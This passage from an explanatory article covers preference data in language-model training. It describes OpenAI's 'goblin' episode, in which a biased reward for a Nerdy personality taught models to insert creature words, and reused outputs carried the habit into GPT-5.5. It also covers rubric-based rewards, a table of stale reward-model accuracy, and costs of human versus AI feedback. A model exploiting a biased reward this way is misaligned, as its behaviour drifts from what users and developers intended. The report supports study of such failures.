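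OpenAI compared training responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher. Differences in subject can't explain this because the task was the same, so the diagnosis is more specific than the one for GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from human comparisons, an AI judge or something else.

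The habit also spread beyond the setting that OpenAI had rewarded. During training, creature words became more common by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI attributes this to reusing some responses from reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and it found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It retired the personality, dropped the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. That model needed an explicit instruction not to mention goblins when used as a coding assistant.

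Reusing a policy's responses can therefore preserve a reward error after the reward is gone, much as self-training can pass on a teacher's mistakes.

In both of OpenAI's cases, users had complained publicly before the company published an explanation. Companies are less likely to publish a post-mortem on an error that nobody outside noticed, or on a feedback reward that worked well. We therefore can't use the published cases to estimate how often rewards based on user feedback go wrong.

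### How developers collect comparisons now

Developers still use user feedback despite these problems. OpenAI's system card says that GPT-5's router, which chooses the model that answers a prompt, keeps learning from signals that include how often users prefer a response. But Meta's character team relies mainly on trained annotators, because it can control the quality of their comparisons much better.

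Lambert says NVIDIA's training combines AI feedback with human preferences bought from the data company Scale AI, as in the work that led to Nemotron-Cascade. Anthropic still uses Constitutional AI and has updated the principles behind it. The research institute Ai2 and the company Hugging Face have trained open models such as Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 using DPO, without a separate reward model.

A newer approach replaces comparisons with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. Lambert's example is a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its rubric requires exactly five artifacts, each from a different culture and period, and also includes a criterion for engaging language. An AI judge checks each response against the list, and the result is the reward. Lambert says rubrics have brought meaningful improvements in scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Developers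 can update a rubric by rewriting it, without collecting the new labels a reward model would need.

Nie and colleagues show how quickly those labels can become outdated. After each new batch of comparisons, they retrained their reward model on all the data so far, at intervals of 25, 31 and 41 days. The table shows the model's accuracy on comparisons that annotators made while chatting with the characters.

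| Reward model trained on data up to | September 23 batch | October 18 batch | November 18 batch | December 29 batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2024 | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October 18, 2024 | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November 18, 2024 | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December 29, 2024 | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

Within a month, a reward model's accuracy on new conversations was close to chance. The older reward models did slightly better at comparing responses in existing conversations, with about 55 to 62% accuracy on new batches. Adding a batch mostly raised accuracy on that batch and did little for earlier ones. Accuracy on all the chat comparisons together rose from 57.3% to 65.0%, but most of this gain came from covering newer conversations, not from judging old ones more accurately. These results support collecting fresh data more strongly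 than Meta's earlier results with Llama 2 did.

Fresh prompts also helped the policy. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from older versions. In an A/B test, the copy trained on fresh prompts had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth than the other.

Buying human comparisons on such a schedule takes planning. In Lambert's example, a contract of about $500,000 delivers weekly batches for six weeks. The first weeks go largely to calibrating instructions, and buyers often discard more of the early data than of later batches. Teams hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. If their training pipeline isn't ready by then, the data can go stale before they use it.

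### Why labs still pay for human preferences

Lambert writes that academic studies find synthetic preference data about as good as human data, yet leading labs still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. He suggests this may be because human data gives finer control over how a product behaves, or because it suits newer kinds of training that shape a model's personality, but says nobody has studied either explanation.

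The academic tests may also be too easy. Many early studies covered only chat, often with an AI judge. Lee and colleagues used human judges, but their comparison covered only short tasks. A lab with a leading model may have no stronger model to do the labeling, although Lee and colleagues' results with a same-size labeler suggest that this matters less than expected.

Bias is a more plausible reason. If AI labels have little noise but a consistent bias, they can look excellent in a short experiment and do damage in a long training run that exploits the bias. Labs that train harder than academics, and release the result to hundreds of millions of people, have more to lose from this. Human feedback can be strongly biased too, as the thumbs-up data for GPT-4o was. Lambert's rule that human data has little bias makes more sense for trained annotators who follow guidelines than for the ratings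 users choose to leave.

Labs may also overvalue their human data. Lambert thinks developers probably spend millions of dollars on preference comparisons that never make it into a final model. Their spending shows that they expect the data to help, but outsiders can't check whether it does without a published comparison on a leading model. Lambert advises trying AI feedback first and expecting to add human data as the operation grows.
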